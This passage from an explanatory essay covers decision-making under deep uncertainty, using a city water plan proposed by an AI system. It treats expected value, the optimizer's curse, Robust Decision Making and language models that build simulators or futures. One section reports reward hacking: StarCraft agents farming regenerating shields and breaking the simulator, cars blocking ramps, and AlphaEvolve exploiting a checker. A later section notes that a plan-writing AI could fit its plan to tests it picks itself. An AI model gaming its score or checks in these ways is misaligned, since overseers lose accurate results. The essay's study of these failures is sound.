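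The same is true of some rules that seem not to use probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad cite a 1972 paper by Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who measured the robustness of a first decision as the share of all acceptable long-run outcomes that can still be reached after it. They noted that this is equivalent to treating every outcome as equally likely and giving acceptable outcomes a value of 1 and the rest 0.

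### What the rule recommends for the city

Suppose one hydrologist gives the wet, as-now, dry and very dry futures probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. A second hydrologist expects a drier climate and gives them 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The council could use either set of probabilities or average the two.

| Probabilities | Tuned plan | Mixed plan | Large works |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hydrologist | **70** | 63.5 | 47 |
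| Halfway between | 59 | **61.5** | 53.75 |
| Second hydrologist | 48 | 59.5 | **60.5** |

Each set of probabilities gives a different option the highest expected value, and the second hydrologist's ranking is the reverse of the first's. The axioms require the council's probabilities to be coherent, but all three sets are, so the axioms don't determine which one the council should use.

A defender of expected value can point to the middle row. A council that trusts the two hydrologists equally should average their probabilities, which leads it to choose the plan that does reasonably well on both views. Expected value can also account for disasters. Broome traces the idea that expected goodness matters, rather than expected money, to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. If the council thinks that running out of water is far worse than the scale allows, it can lower the tuned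 plan's score in a very dry future from 0 to −100. On the first hydrologist's probabilities, the tuned plan's expected value then falls from 70 to 60, below the mixed plan's, although a very dry future still has only a one-in-ten chance.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that maximizing expected value means planning for the most likely future. It is a weaker reply to the central worry that Mogensen and Thorstad find in the work on Robust Decision Making. The worry is that the plan that is best under one's best-guess probabilities may be poor, or even catastrophic, under others that the evidence doesn't rule out. Trusting the hydrologists equally is another guess, and a council that trusted the first hydrologist twice as much would go back to the tuned plan.

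The axioms also require a council to be able to rank any two plans. People with very little evidence may reasonably decline to do this, which is why some philosophers prefer decision rules that use a set of probabilities for each outcome instead of a single one. The axioms also treat the council as a single agent with consistent preferences. Even if each member's preferences are consistent, majority votes can favor plan A over B, B over C, and C over A.

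### The plan that looks best is usually overrated

Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, the AI system's expected value for each plan would be an estimate with some error, and a plan is more likely to rank first if the error overstates its value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the top-ranked plan's estimate is therefore too high on average, even if each plan's estimate is unbiased on its own.

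Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the plan with the highest estimate the winner and the plan with the highest true value the best plan. They may or may not be the same plan. Then:

winner's estimate − winner's true value
≥ winner's estimate − best plan's true value
≥ best plan's estimate − best plan's true value

The first step holds because no plan is truly worth more than the best plan, and the second because no plan has a higher estimate than the winner. The last line averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the first line, the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds its true value, must average zero or more.

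The curse gets worse as more plans are compared. The figures below assume that all the plans are equally good and that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler give figures for up to ten plans. The figures for more than ten follow from the same formula. If F(v) is the chance that one estimate falls below v, the chance that all n estimates do is F(v)ⁿ.

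Suppose every plan is really worth 60 points and the estimates have a standard deviation of 5. The best-looking of ten plans will appear to be worth about 68, and the best-looking of a thousand about 76. A council that asked a consultant for ten options and an AI system for a thousand would probably conclude that the AI system had found a much better plan, even though the extra 8 points came entirely from comparing more plans.

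Real plans differ in quality, which reduces the optimizer's curse, but by less than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their original paper gave an average overestimate of 0.22 standard deviations for the chosen plan's value. Their 2007 correction fixed an error in the simulation and raised this to 0.54. The best plan has the highest estimate 73% of the time in this example.

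Shared errors also reduce the curse. If a mistake about the cost of concrete raises every plan's estimate by the same amount, it doesn't change which plan ranks highest. But a mistaken rainfall forecast can change the ranking, because it raises the estimate for the tuned plan much more than the estimate for the large works.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the curse doesn't mean the optimizer is making bad decisions. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the plan with the highest one is still the best bet. The mistake is to take that estimate at face value. This matters when the council compares the new plan with keeping the old reservoir or decides how much to borrow.

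### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism and pull it towards what one would have expected before the analysis. That earlier expectation is the prior, and statisticians call the pull shrinkage. In the simplest case:

adjusted estimate = prior mean + b × (estimate − prior mean)

b = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

b is close to 1 when plans differ a lot and the estimates are precise, so the estimate hardly changes, and close to 0 when plans are similar and the estimates are noisy.

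*SAGE* (2026) applies this formula to an AI system that improves the instructions given to language models. The system kept the best-scoring version in each of several rounds, and the rounds together appeared to produce a 29.4% gain. *SAGE* describes this figure as biased upward and shrinks the estimated gain from each round. The shrinkage is large because the measurement noise was larger than the real differences between versions.

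Shrinkage can change the ranking as well as the numbers. Suppose the council believes that plans of this kind are worth about 60, with a standard deviation of 5. Plan A has an estimate of 76 with a standard error of 10, and plan B has an estimate of 70 with a standard error of 5. A's estimate shrinks to 63.2 and B's to 65, so B ranks higher. But if the council believes that such plans vary more widely, with a standard deviation of 15, A's estimate shrinks only to 71.1 and B's to 69, so A ranks higher.

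The correction therefore depends on knowing how good plans of this kind usually are and how much they vary. Companies that run many online experiments can estimate both from past results. Even then, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta, 2025) warns that the correction is sensitive to the choice of prior. A 2026 version reports that no other model should beat simple shrinkage when the prior is exactly right, but that simple shrinkage performs worse as the true effects move away from the prior. The city has no completed fifty-year water plans from which to estimate a prior. Ben-Haim raises the same objection, asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from.

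Some corrections don't need a prior. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several for randomized experiments and finds that cross-fitting, which uses separate data to choose an option and to measure its value, works best when the options are similar. The council could similarly ask an engineer to rerun the AI system's chosen plan on newly generated rainfall and report the new score. This would remove the part of the overestimate that came from lucky rainfall in the first runs. It wouldn't remove any error in the simulator, because the new runs would contain the same error.

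### How a search finds the faults in a model

As with the faulty carbon-price software, a powerful search tends to find the policies that an error in the simulator or the objective favours. AI researchers call this reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems and distinguishes flaws in the score from flaws in the simulated world. One project had both. Researchers rewarded a team of agents in the video game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents let the shields recover so that they could damage them again, instead of destroying the units. After the researchers closed that loophole, the agents broke the simulator itself.

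An experiment with a simulated pandemic is closer to public policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a model of COVID-19 in which an algorithm receives test results and sets the level of lockdown. They trained one version of the algorithm on a proxy, a stand-in for the full objective that ignored the political damage from certain decisions. They then scored it on the full objective, where scores closer to zero are better.

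| Policy | Median result on the full objective |
|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline, without optimization | −12.26 |
| Optimized on the proxy | −29.57 |
| Optimized on the full objective | −2.65 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective gave a much worse result than not optimizing at all. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, write that even carefully considered proxies often fail to produce the behaviour people wanted once an algorithm optimizes them. People often misjudge how small rewards add up over time, or which actions will earn the most reward.

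Laidlaw and colleagues checked that the pandemic proxy rose and fell with the full objective under the baseline policy, but their traffic example shows why this check isn't enough. Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow when people drive normally, because higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But when an algorithm controlled some of the cars and maximized average speed, it used them to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely while the cars on the ramps were stuck. Human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp, so data on ordinary driving could not have exposed the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by penalizing policies that strayed far from the baseline, which is one of several AI designs that limit optimization.

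More capable systems have the same problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes loopholes found by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs. In some tasks a quantity had to stay positive everywhere, but the checking software tested it only at selected points, and the system exploited the gaps. A water plan that a system optimized against four rainfall scenarios could have a similar weakness in the conditions between them.

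Something like this may already have shaped climate policy. Many models that search for the cheapest way to keep warming below 2°C rely on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. *Climate policy decision making in contexts of deep uncertainty* (Workman, Darch and colleagues, 2021) argues that the heavy use of one such technology, bioenergy with carbon capture, reflects the models' assumptions and structure as much as the technology's merits. Many removal technologies have no large-scale track record, so their costs in the models are partly guesses. A cost-minimizing model will use a lot of any technology whose assumed cost is too low. Workman and colleagues object most to treating the resulting pathways as policy targets.

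### What happened to Brazil's reservoirs

*How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (Brigatto, Street and Dias Garcia, 2026) examines what went wrong in Brazil's use of an optimizer to make real decisions about water. Hydropower produced 57.7% of the country's electricity in 2025. Official software, which uses conventional optimization rather than a language model, decides how much water to release and how much to save. Releasing water is cheap today, but if the reservoirs run low, the country has to burn more fuel later. The software's main quantity is the water value, the future cost the country avoids by storing one more unit of water.

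The software needs a forecast of how much water will flow into the reservoirs. The official forecasting model assumes that flows will return to their average in a record that starts in 1931, but during the long droughts of the past decade or so, they often didn't. Official forecasts from 2011 to 2026 were too high on average, by a statistically significant margin. When the forecast is high, the software puts a low value on stored water, releases more of it, and postpones the use of fuel-burning plants. Brigatto and colleagues prove that in a simplified system, an overly optimistic forecast never reduces the release from the same starting level. The effect is largest in dry periods, when water matters most.

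The operators could see the reservoirs falling and repeatedly overrode the software by running extra fuel-burning plants. In the 2021 crisis, these interventions cost consumers more than $3.8 billion. At times, stored energy was below the plan made six months earlier by about a third of the reservoirs' total capacity.

These records can't prove that the forecasts caused the trouble, because other rules and simplifications also affected the reservoirs. Brigatto and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on a detailed model of the Brazilian system. They prepared one policy with the official forecasts and another with corrected ones, and tested both on the same 2,000 rainfall scenarios. The policy based on the official forecasts led to emptier reservoirs, sharper price peaks, a greater risk of shortages and higher expected costs. This is strong evidence that the official forecasts cause these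 problems in the model, and fairly good evidence that they do so in Brazil.

The software optimized correctly, with no need for a bug or a clever exploit, but the forecast it used was too optimistic, so the errors were all in the same direction.

### Where optimizing works

The people who developed Robust Decision Making support optimizing when risks are well defined. In such cases, Lempert, Groves, Popper and Bankes wrote in 2006, "quantitative analysis should clearly aim to identify optimal strategies" (quoted in Mogensen and Thorstad). Workman and colleagues likewise see a critical role for modelling where the extent of the uncertainty suits it.

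The case for choosing the option with the highest expected value is stronger when the decision comes up many times. Suppose a rule for choosing which pipes to replace saves the city an average of $2,000 a job, with a standard deviation of $10,000. If the savings are roughly normally distributed, the rule has a 42% chance of losing money on any one job. Over 400 independent jobs, the standard error of the average saving is $500, so an overall loss is extremely unlikely. Broome's argument doesn't depend on repetition, since the axioms apply to a single choice too. But repetition lets the city check its probabilities and recover from bad luck.

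Dharna and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from the board game Diplomacy. Meta's Diplodocus system, playing as Germany, often gambled on a naval opening that left it exposed to an attack by France. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, suspected that experienced players could improve their average results by copying this opening. He still wouldn't play it in full, because he hated throwing away a game in which he might otherwise have done very well. Someone who plays hundreds of games has good reason to care mostly about the average, but the city has less reason to, because it will build its reservoir only once.

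The model should also have a record of predicting results under the conditions in which people will use it, and feedback should arrive soon enough to correct it. Frequent feedback isn't sufficient, though. In Brazil, the operators received new data every month, but the bias lasted for more than a decade. Good rains in 2022 and 2023 brought the reservoirs back towards the planned levels, which made the software look well calibrated. Brigatto and colleagues warn that a run of wet years can build confidence in an optimistic forecast until a drought shows it to be wrong. A council that wants to test a water model should therefore look separately at its errors in dry years.

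Finally, the worst loss should be one that the city can absorb. Otherwise the expected value may depend mostly on the least reliable number in the analysis. If a plan could lead to a disaster that the council scores at −1,000, raising the probability of that disaster from 1% to 3% lowers the plan's expected value by about 20 points. That is three times the gap between the tuned and mixed plans on the first hydrologist's probabilities, and nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk for the 2070s.

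Some parts of the AI system's plan, such as pipe repair, meet these conditions quite well, but the choice of reservoir size meets almost none of them. The city replaces pipes every week, sees within a year or two whether leaks have fallen, and loses little if the system picks the wrong street. It can therefore let the system optimize the repair schedule and check the results.

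## How is a recommendation stress-tested against many futures?

The council can let the AI system optimize pipe repairs, but the size of the reservoir needs a different kind of analysis. Robust Decision Making (RDM) starts with a proposed plan and searches for futures in which the plan fails. People then change the plan and test it again. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

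### The steps of the method

The work begins with a conversation. Analysts meet the people who will make the decision and those who will live with it, and together they draw up four lists. For the city, the lists might look like this:

- Goals: water restrictions on no more than 30 days a year, bills that poorer households can pay, and enough water left in the river for fish.
- Levers: the size of the reservoir, leak repair, prices, conservation and the date of the recycling plant.
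- Uncertainties: rainfall, population, farm demand, energy costs and how much people cut their use when prices rise.
- Models: the equations that turn a set of levers and a set of uncertainties into results for each goal.

The analysts then build the ensemble by giving each uncertainty a range instead of a probability and drawing many combinations of values from those ranges. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten values for each of seven uncertainties would mean ten million futures. A common shortcut is Latin hypercube sampling. To draw 300 futures, the analysts cut each range into 300 equal slices and combine the slices at random, using every slice exactly once. This covers the whole of each range but leaves most combinations untested.

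A computer runs each plan through each future and records the result for every goal separately. The analysts look for what the failures have in common, and the parties revise the plan. They can add something that helps under the bad conditions, such as an emergency pipeline to a neighbouring city. They can also try to make those conditions less likely, for instance with building rules that slow the growth in demand. Then they run the revised plan through the futures again, preferably with some new ones added, because a change that fixes one weakness can create another.

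### Why the plan comes before the futures

Planners more often start with a forecast than with a proposed policy. Experts agree on the forecast, and analysts find the best policy for it. Under deep uncertainty, this process tends to stall at the forecast, because anyone who dislikes the resulting policy has good grounds for attacking it. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions in these conditions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

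Starting with the plan also leaves people with less to argue about. The parties may disagree about thirty uncertainties, but if the tuned plan meets its goals at any plausible electricity price, farmers and engineers don't need to agree on what the price will be.

Scenario workshops, a common alternative, start by choosing the futures. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) says that a workshop typically produces three to five stories, often by crossing the two most uncertain factors to make four themes. These stories can help people think, but if nobody has looked at how a particular plan works, they may all miss the combination of factors that would make it fail.

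A search that starts with one plan produces findings that apply only to that plan, so each serious alternative needs its own search. The tuned plan relies on rainfall, for example, and the conditions that ruin it are roughly those in which the large works do best.

### Finding the conditions that break a plan

Scenario discovery is the statistical search for those conditions. Suppose analysts test the tuned plan in 100 futures, which combine ten levels of rainfall loss (0, 3, 6 and so on up to 27%) with ten levels of demand growth (0, 5, 10 and so on up to 45%). The plan fails if it breaks the council's limit on water restrictions. These results are invented:

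| Rainfall loss | The plan fails if demand grows by | Failing futures |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 15% or more | 7 |
| 24% | 20% or more | 6 |
| 21% | 25% or more | 5 |
| 18% | 35% or more | 3 |
| 15% | 40% or more | 2 |
| 12% | 45% | 1 |
| 9% or less | It never fails | 0 |

The pattern is easy to see with two uncertainties, but finding it with fifteen takes an algorithm, usually the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Friedman and Fisher devised. *REDS* (2019) describes PRIM as the state of the art for scenario discovery.

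PRIM starts with a box that contains all the futures. At each step, it compares thin slices at both ends of each uncertainty's range, thirty slices for fifteen uncertainties, and removes the one whose removal leaves the highest share of failures in the remaining box. It is called "patient" because each slice is a small fraction of what remains, often 5 or 10%, so one poor cut does little harm. *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies for Survival Bump Hunting using Recursive Peeling Methods* (2015) explains that the two main settings users control are the size of the slice and the smallest box they will accept. A final step called pasting puts a slice back wherever that raises the share of failures in the box. *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014) sets out this step formally.

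Two measures describe a box:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

High coverage means the box misses few failures, and high density means it contains few false alarms. In the city's case, the algorithm can peel away whole levels of rainfall or demand. Because these slices differ slightly in size, the version below always removes the outer level with the lowest share of failures.

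| Peels so far | Rainfall loss of at least | Demand growth of at least | Futures in box | Failures in box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100 | 24 | 100% | 24% |
| 7 | 12% | 15% | 42 | 24 | 100% | 57% |
| 8 | 15% | 15% | 35 | 23 | 96% | 66% |
| 9 | 15% | 20% | 30 | 22 | 92% | 73% |
| 10 | 18% | 20% | 24 | 20 | 83% | 83% |
| 11 | 21% | 20% | 18 | 17 | 71% | 94% |
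| 12 | 21% | 25% | 15 | 15 | 63% | 100% |

The first seven peels remove only futures in which the plan works, so they lose no coverage. After that, every gain in density reduces coverage, and somebody has to decide where to stop. The box after ten peels is a reasonable choice. It shows the council that the tuned plan is likely to fail if rainfall drops by 18% or more while demand grows by 20% or more. The box misses four failures and includes four futures in which the plan succeeds.

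Those errors arise because a box cannot follow the sloping edge of the failure zone. *REDS* mentions a variant of PRIM that can draw sloping edges. The fit may be closer, but a council will find "dry and growing fast" easier to remember than a formula that adds rainfall loss to a fraction of demand growth. There is a similar trade-off with CART, a rival algorithm that sorts futures with a decision tree. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) notes that CART often scores better on coverage and density, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis. The paper also describes newer methods that save computing time by running each new simulation where more data would help most.

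The 83% density is a share of the futures the analysts chose to test, not a probability, so it doesn't measure how likely a dry, fast-growing 2060s is. The initial 24% failure rate also depends on which futures they chose. If they had also tested ten levels of increased rainfall in which the plan always worked, the rate would have fallen to 12% with no change to the plan.

Analysts can reintroduce probabilities at the end, when there are fewer of them to argue about. Suppose the tuned plan scores 20 points more than the mixed plan on average outside the box and 40 points less inside it. The two plans then have equal expected values if the chance of landing in the box is one in three, because 20 × ⅔ = 40 × ⅓. The hydrologists only have to judge whether the chance of a dry and fast-growing city is above or below a third, rather than agree on a full set of odds. People who disagree about the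 exact figure may still give the same answer.

### What regret shows about the three plans

Regret measures each plan against the others rather than against a fixed standard. The results below come from the council's original table of four futures.

| Plan | Wet | As now | Dry | Very dry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned plan | 0 | 0 | 35 | 80 | **80** |
| Mixed plan | 5 | 30 | 10 | 35 | **35** |
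| Large works | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | **60** |

The mixed plan is not the best in any of the four futures, so a system that was certain of one of them would never recommend it. But it is never more than 35 points behind the best plan. The table also shows the council what each plan depends on. The tuned plan depends on there being no drought. The large works depend on the climate changing, and if it doesn't, the city will have spent a great deal on a desalination plant it didn't need.

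Each plan's largest regret comes from a single future, so the measure is sensitive to which futures are in the ensemble. Without the very dry future, the largest regrets would be 35 for the tuned plan, 30 for the mixed plan and 60 for the large works, leaving the tuned and mixed plans almost level. The case against the tuned plan largely depends on the very dry future, so the council should spend its time judging whether that future is plausible.

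The council could also send the tuned plan back for revision. If the AI system brings the recycling plant forward ten years, the new version might score 55, 90, 50 and 25. Its largest regret would then be 55 (80 − 25, in the very dry future). That is much lower than 80 but still higher than the mixed plan's largest regret, so another round of changes may be worthwhile.

### Two studies of climate policy

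*Carrots and Sticks for New Technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000) was among the first studies to apply this approach to an ongoing policy dispute. Economists had long argued that a carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than subsidies for new technology, but many governments liked subsidies. Robalino and Lempert simulated an economy of many buyers who wanted different things from a technology and could learn about it from one another. They then compared the regret from a tax alone with the regret from a tax combined with subsidies across many plausible futures.

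The combined policy did best where early buyers greatly benefited everyone else. This was the case when buyers' needs varied widely and either the technology improved as more people bought it or cautious buyers could learn from the experience of bolder ones. The subsidies looked like a promising hedge if policymakers thought there was even a modest chance that these benefits were large or that climate damage would be serious. Lempert was still using the choice between taxes and subsidies to demonstrate RDM in 2025.

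In his doctoral research at RAND's graduate school, Molina-Perez (2016) asked which mix of taxes and subsidies would spread clean energy around the world fast enough. He combined 12 versions of how the climate responds to emissions with 300 combinations of seven technological factors to make 3,600 futures. These factors included how productive clean energy research is and how easily poorer countries can adopt the results. He tested seven policies and a baseline with no further action. Rich and emerging regions acted separately in two of the policies and cooperated to some degree in the other five, in some cases through the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries.

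Carbon taxes moved the simulated world away from fossil fuels, but in many futures they did so too slowly to keep warming below 2°C. Separate taxes and subsidies worked better, though mainly in futures where the climate was not very sensitive to emissions. Technology mattered as much as climate. In most groups of futures where clean technology spread slowly to emerging countries, no policy met both the climate target and a cost limit of 10%.

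No policy was robust across all the futures, so Molina-Perez identified the policy with the least regret in each region of the ensemble and worked out when governments should switch. They would begin with separate carbon taxes. If the climate turned out to respond slowly and clean technology both advanced quickly and spread easily, separate taxes and subsidies would be enough. If the technology advanced quickly but spread poorly, the Green Climate Fund would have to help. Knowing when to switch is more useful than having a single recommended policy, but the results depend on a 10% cost limit, which was an arbitrary choice. A government willing to pay 12% might find acceptable policies for futures where none met the 10% limit.

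### Testing a plan that an AI system wrote

When an AI system proposes a plan, the overseer should set the goals and define failure before seeing how the plan scores. Otherwise the overseer may adjust the standard to fit the plan. For example, if the plan leads to 35 days of restrictions in a dry decade, a council that had a 30-day limit in mind can easily persuade itself that 35 is acceptable.

A separate team or AI system should then search for futures in which the plan fails. If the system that wrote the plan also picks the test futures, it can do well by fitting the plan to the tests, just as an optimizer exploits gaps in its simulator. Banking offers a partial precedent, since regulators such as the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank supply adverse economic scenarios for stress tests, in addition to the tests that banks design for themselves (*LLM-Generated Counterfactual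 Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, 2025).

Testers can use an optimizer to search for the mildest conditions that make the plan fail, rather than relying on random sampling. In the hundred futures above, a 12% loss of rainfall is enough to cause failure if demand grows by 45%, but it takes a 27% loss if demand grows by 15%. An engineer should check each failure the optimizer finds, because some will be software errors rather than real weaknesses.

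Any plan will fail in some future, and a determined tester can always find one. Two precautions keep the test fair. The parties should agree on the ranges of the uncertainties before the search starts, so that no one can defeat a plan by assuming an absurdly severe drought. The testers should also run the alternatives, including the present reservoir and pipes, through every future in which the new plan fails, because a future in which both fail is no reason to keep the present system.

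Revision needs a similar safeguard. An AI system could produce a hundred revised plans in an afternoon, each a little better suited to the futures in which the last one failed, and the final version might be robust only to those futures. The testers should hold back some futures and use them only once, to test the plan the council is about to vote on.

### Language models as model builders

Skilled people need a long time to draw up the lists and write the simulator, and researchers have begun to hand some of this work to language models. In the most direct test, Pei and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.2 Instant build simulators in four steps. ChatGPT had to list the parts of the problem, describe it from the viewpoints of different parties, merge those viewpoints into one model, and write the program.

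They used two standard problems. In one, a town earns money from activities that pollute a lake, which suffers irreversible damage if pollution passes a threshold. In the other, a wind-power company bids in an electricity market without knowing how much power it will produce or what its rivals will bid. The team described the market problem once in full and once briefly, which made three cases in total, and ran each case four times.

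| Average number of corrections needed | Lake | Market, full description | Market, brief description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the parts of the problem | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Describing the parties' viewpoints | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Merging them into one model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing the program | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The simulators worked after three to six corrections on average. The lake program matched the standard version, apart from random variation, when the regulator's intervention was switched off. An earlier test in *LLM-assisted initial problem conceptualization in decision-making under deep uncertainty* (Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2025) had similar results with ChatGPT-5 and slightly worse ones with other common models.

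An overseer can learn more from the mistakes than from the averages. In one run of the lake problem, the program searched for the pollution threshold within the wrong limits, so it got the threshold wrong under the default settings. It also produced the wrong distribution of natural pollution. Pei and colleagues warn that such code can run without crashing and still give incorrect results. They caught these errors because they knew what the answer should be, but a city that asks for a simulator of its own aquifer has no standard version to compare it with.

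With the brief description, the model at first left out how demand was determined, how the producers behaved and the penalty for delivering too little power. People supplied these from the full description, which they already had. The model's output also included a suggestion that some quantities treated as fixed in the description might drift over the long term, and the team had the model remove it to match the original problem. That was right for the experiment, but in a real fifty-year plan the council needs to know that average demand might not stay constant.

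Newer models will make fewer programming errors, but people still need ways to tell a good simulator from a bad one. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) found few techniques for judging how accurately language models turn written descriptions into cause-and-effect diagrams, and called for a standard set of tests. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) has since ranked models on how well they draw such diagrams and discuss a simulator's behaviour and faults.

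### Language models as a source of futures

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used a language model to build the ensemble of futures. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played five experts discussing Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts chose 15 factors, such as public acceptance and the strength of climate policy, and gave each three levels, which allows over 14 million combinations. They then scored how strongly each level of one factor supports or hinders each level of another, from −3 to +3, and said how confident they were in each score.

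A conventional program used the scores to produce 10,000 pathways from 2025 to 2050. In each run, it added random shocks and varied the scores, with larger variations where the experts were less confident. Ross and Ross kept the full discussions, more than 250,000 words, so people can trace each score to the argument for it. They say the process takes days instead of months. Few cities could afford to convene human experts for that many judgments.

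The later stages suit a stress test less well. A screening step first removed any of the 10,000 pathways that had awkward patterns, including backsliding after progress and sudden large shifts without a credible story. Ten simulated stakeholders then chose one of the remaining pathways, with instructions to prefer those that reach net-zero emissions by 2050. The screening is reasonable for finding a sensible central scenario, but an overseer who wants to know what could break a plan should keep the removed pathways, since governments do backslide. Ross and Ross also acknowledge that their method does not model a complete break with the existing system.

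Having one model play every expert can also produce too little disagreement. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compared panels of simulated forecasters with the professionals whom the European Central Bank surveys. The simulated panels were about as accurate, even on data from after the model's training, but their forecasts were much closer together than the human experts' were, despite the variety of characters the model played. This is a serious fault in an ensemble, though it hardly matters for a single forecast, because it makes the ranges too narrow and the plan look safer than it is.

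*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes the same tendency in simulated members of the public, who act like an "average persona" and vary less than real people. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) adds that language models may underrepresent minority views and overlook subtle feedbacks and differences in power. In the city, a simulation might therefore include no residents who refuse to pay the higher water bill.

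Abdelwahed and colleagues avoid this problem by using logical search to generate futures. People write down which events can happen and under what conditions, and the Polyscene software finds every distinct outcome reachable in a limited number of events. It doesn't rank outcomes by likelihood, so it doesn't favor familiar futures over strange ones. Starting from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, it produced eight scenarios. Across these, five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war, and three of those wars had broken out by January 2026. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios included the blocking of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea in late 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

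The record is encouraging, though the team published its rules in October 2026, so hindsight may have influenced them. The miss is typical of the method, because even an exhaustive search can find only what its rules allow.

Language models can also explain results to the council, which is probably safer than having them invent the futures, since the numbers come from the simulator. But *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that such summaries may describe causes that the simulation does not contain. If a summary attributes a shortage to population growth, someone should rerun the simulation without that growth and check whether the shortage still occurs.

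### Blind spots, cost and limited use

The most serious objection to RDM is that an ensemble leaves out whatever its builders overlook, and all ten thousand futures can share the same wrong equation. If nobody lists contamination of the aquifer as an uncertainty, the plan will pass every test and the council will feel more confident than it should. A large ensemble may make this worse, because the number of futures is impressive although the list of uncertainties behind them is short.

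The objection is correct, but it applies at least as strongly to a single forecast, which uses the same equations with only one set of assumptions. Testers can also anticipate some blind spots. Most simulations assume that people will carry out the plan as written. EGU's *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty for Planning Water Systems Adaptation* (2026), a collection of conference abstracts, includes work by Lau, Reed and Gold on water utilities that share infrastructure. Earlier research had shown that modest departures from an agreed plan could leave the partners more exposed to shortages and financial trouble. Lau and colleagues therefore included such departures in their search for a plan, and found strategies that held up better when partners deviated. Testers of an AI system's plan could likewise simulate the city raising prices five years late.

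It also helps to use several independently built models and to ask people outside the project what is missing. A language model can add to the list of uncertainties with little effort, but it should not be the only contributor or the model that wrote the plan.

The other complaint is that the method takes too many resources and that few people use it. In the same collection, Gold and colleagues report that DMDU still has limited use in practice. They found 28 guides and 16 software tools, but the guides were mostly introductory and the tools had persistent trouble with large problems. Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. In 2014, RAND and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used a high-performance computer to repeat the simulations from a Colorado River study over a lunch break. The original simulations had taken a whole summer. People still need a lot of time to agree on goals,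 check the simulator and argue about the results.

Stress-testing can take a few months of analysis, which costs little compared with a reservoir that will cost hundreds of millions and last for fifty years, but it is not worth doing when a small town is choosing between two pumps. Large water agencies have found it worthwhile. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, which supplies 19 million people, has used methods for decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) since 2010. Henry Graumlich, who has taken part in its planning for more than fifteen years, calls the district's current work on a climate adaptation plan "a messy process", with money problems and less reliable supplies adding to the uncertainty.

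## Is "good enough in most futures" a sound rule?

A stress test shows the council how each plan does in thousands of futures, but the council still has to choose a plan. DMDU researchers are sometimes reluctant to recommend a rule for that choice. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that RDM "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to consider. Even so, DMDU researchers tend to favour robust satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad examined the case for this rule, which they found philosophers had hardly discussed despite its popularity.

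### Three meanings of satisficing

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to describe a way of ending a search. Someone selling a house, for example, sets a minimum price, considers offers one at a time, and accepts the first that reaches it. This makes sense when finding more offers takes time and effort, but it makes less sense for a council whose AI system can compare thousands of plans overnight. It also gives a lot of power to whoever decides the order in which the council reads the plans. If the council wanted any plan that scores at least 50 in two of the four futures, and read the AI system's tuned plan first, it would accept that plan without considering the others.

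In 1984, the philosopher Michael Slote used "satisficing" to mean that people are permitted to choose an option that is good enough. In his view, a seller may accept a good price even when getting a higher one would take no extra effort and the seller would prefer it. By the same reasoning, a council might be permitted to pick a water plan that does worse than another in every future.

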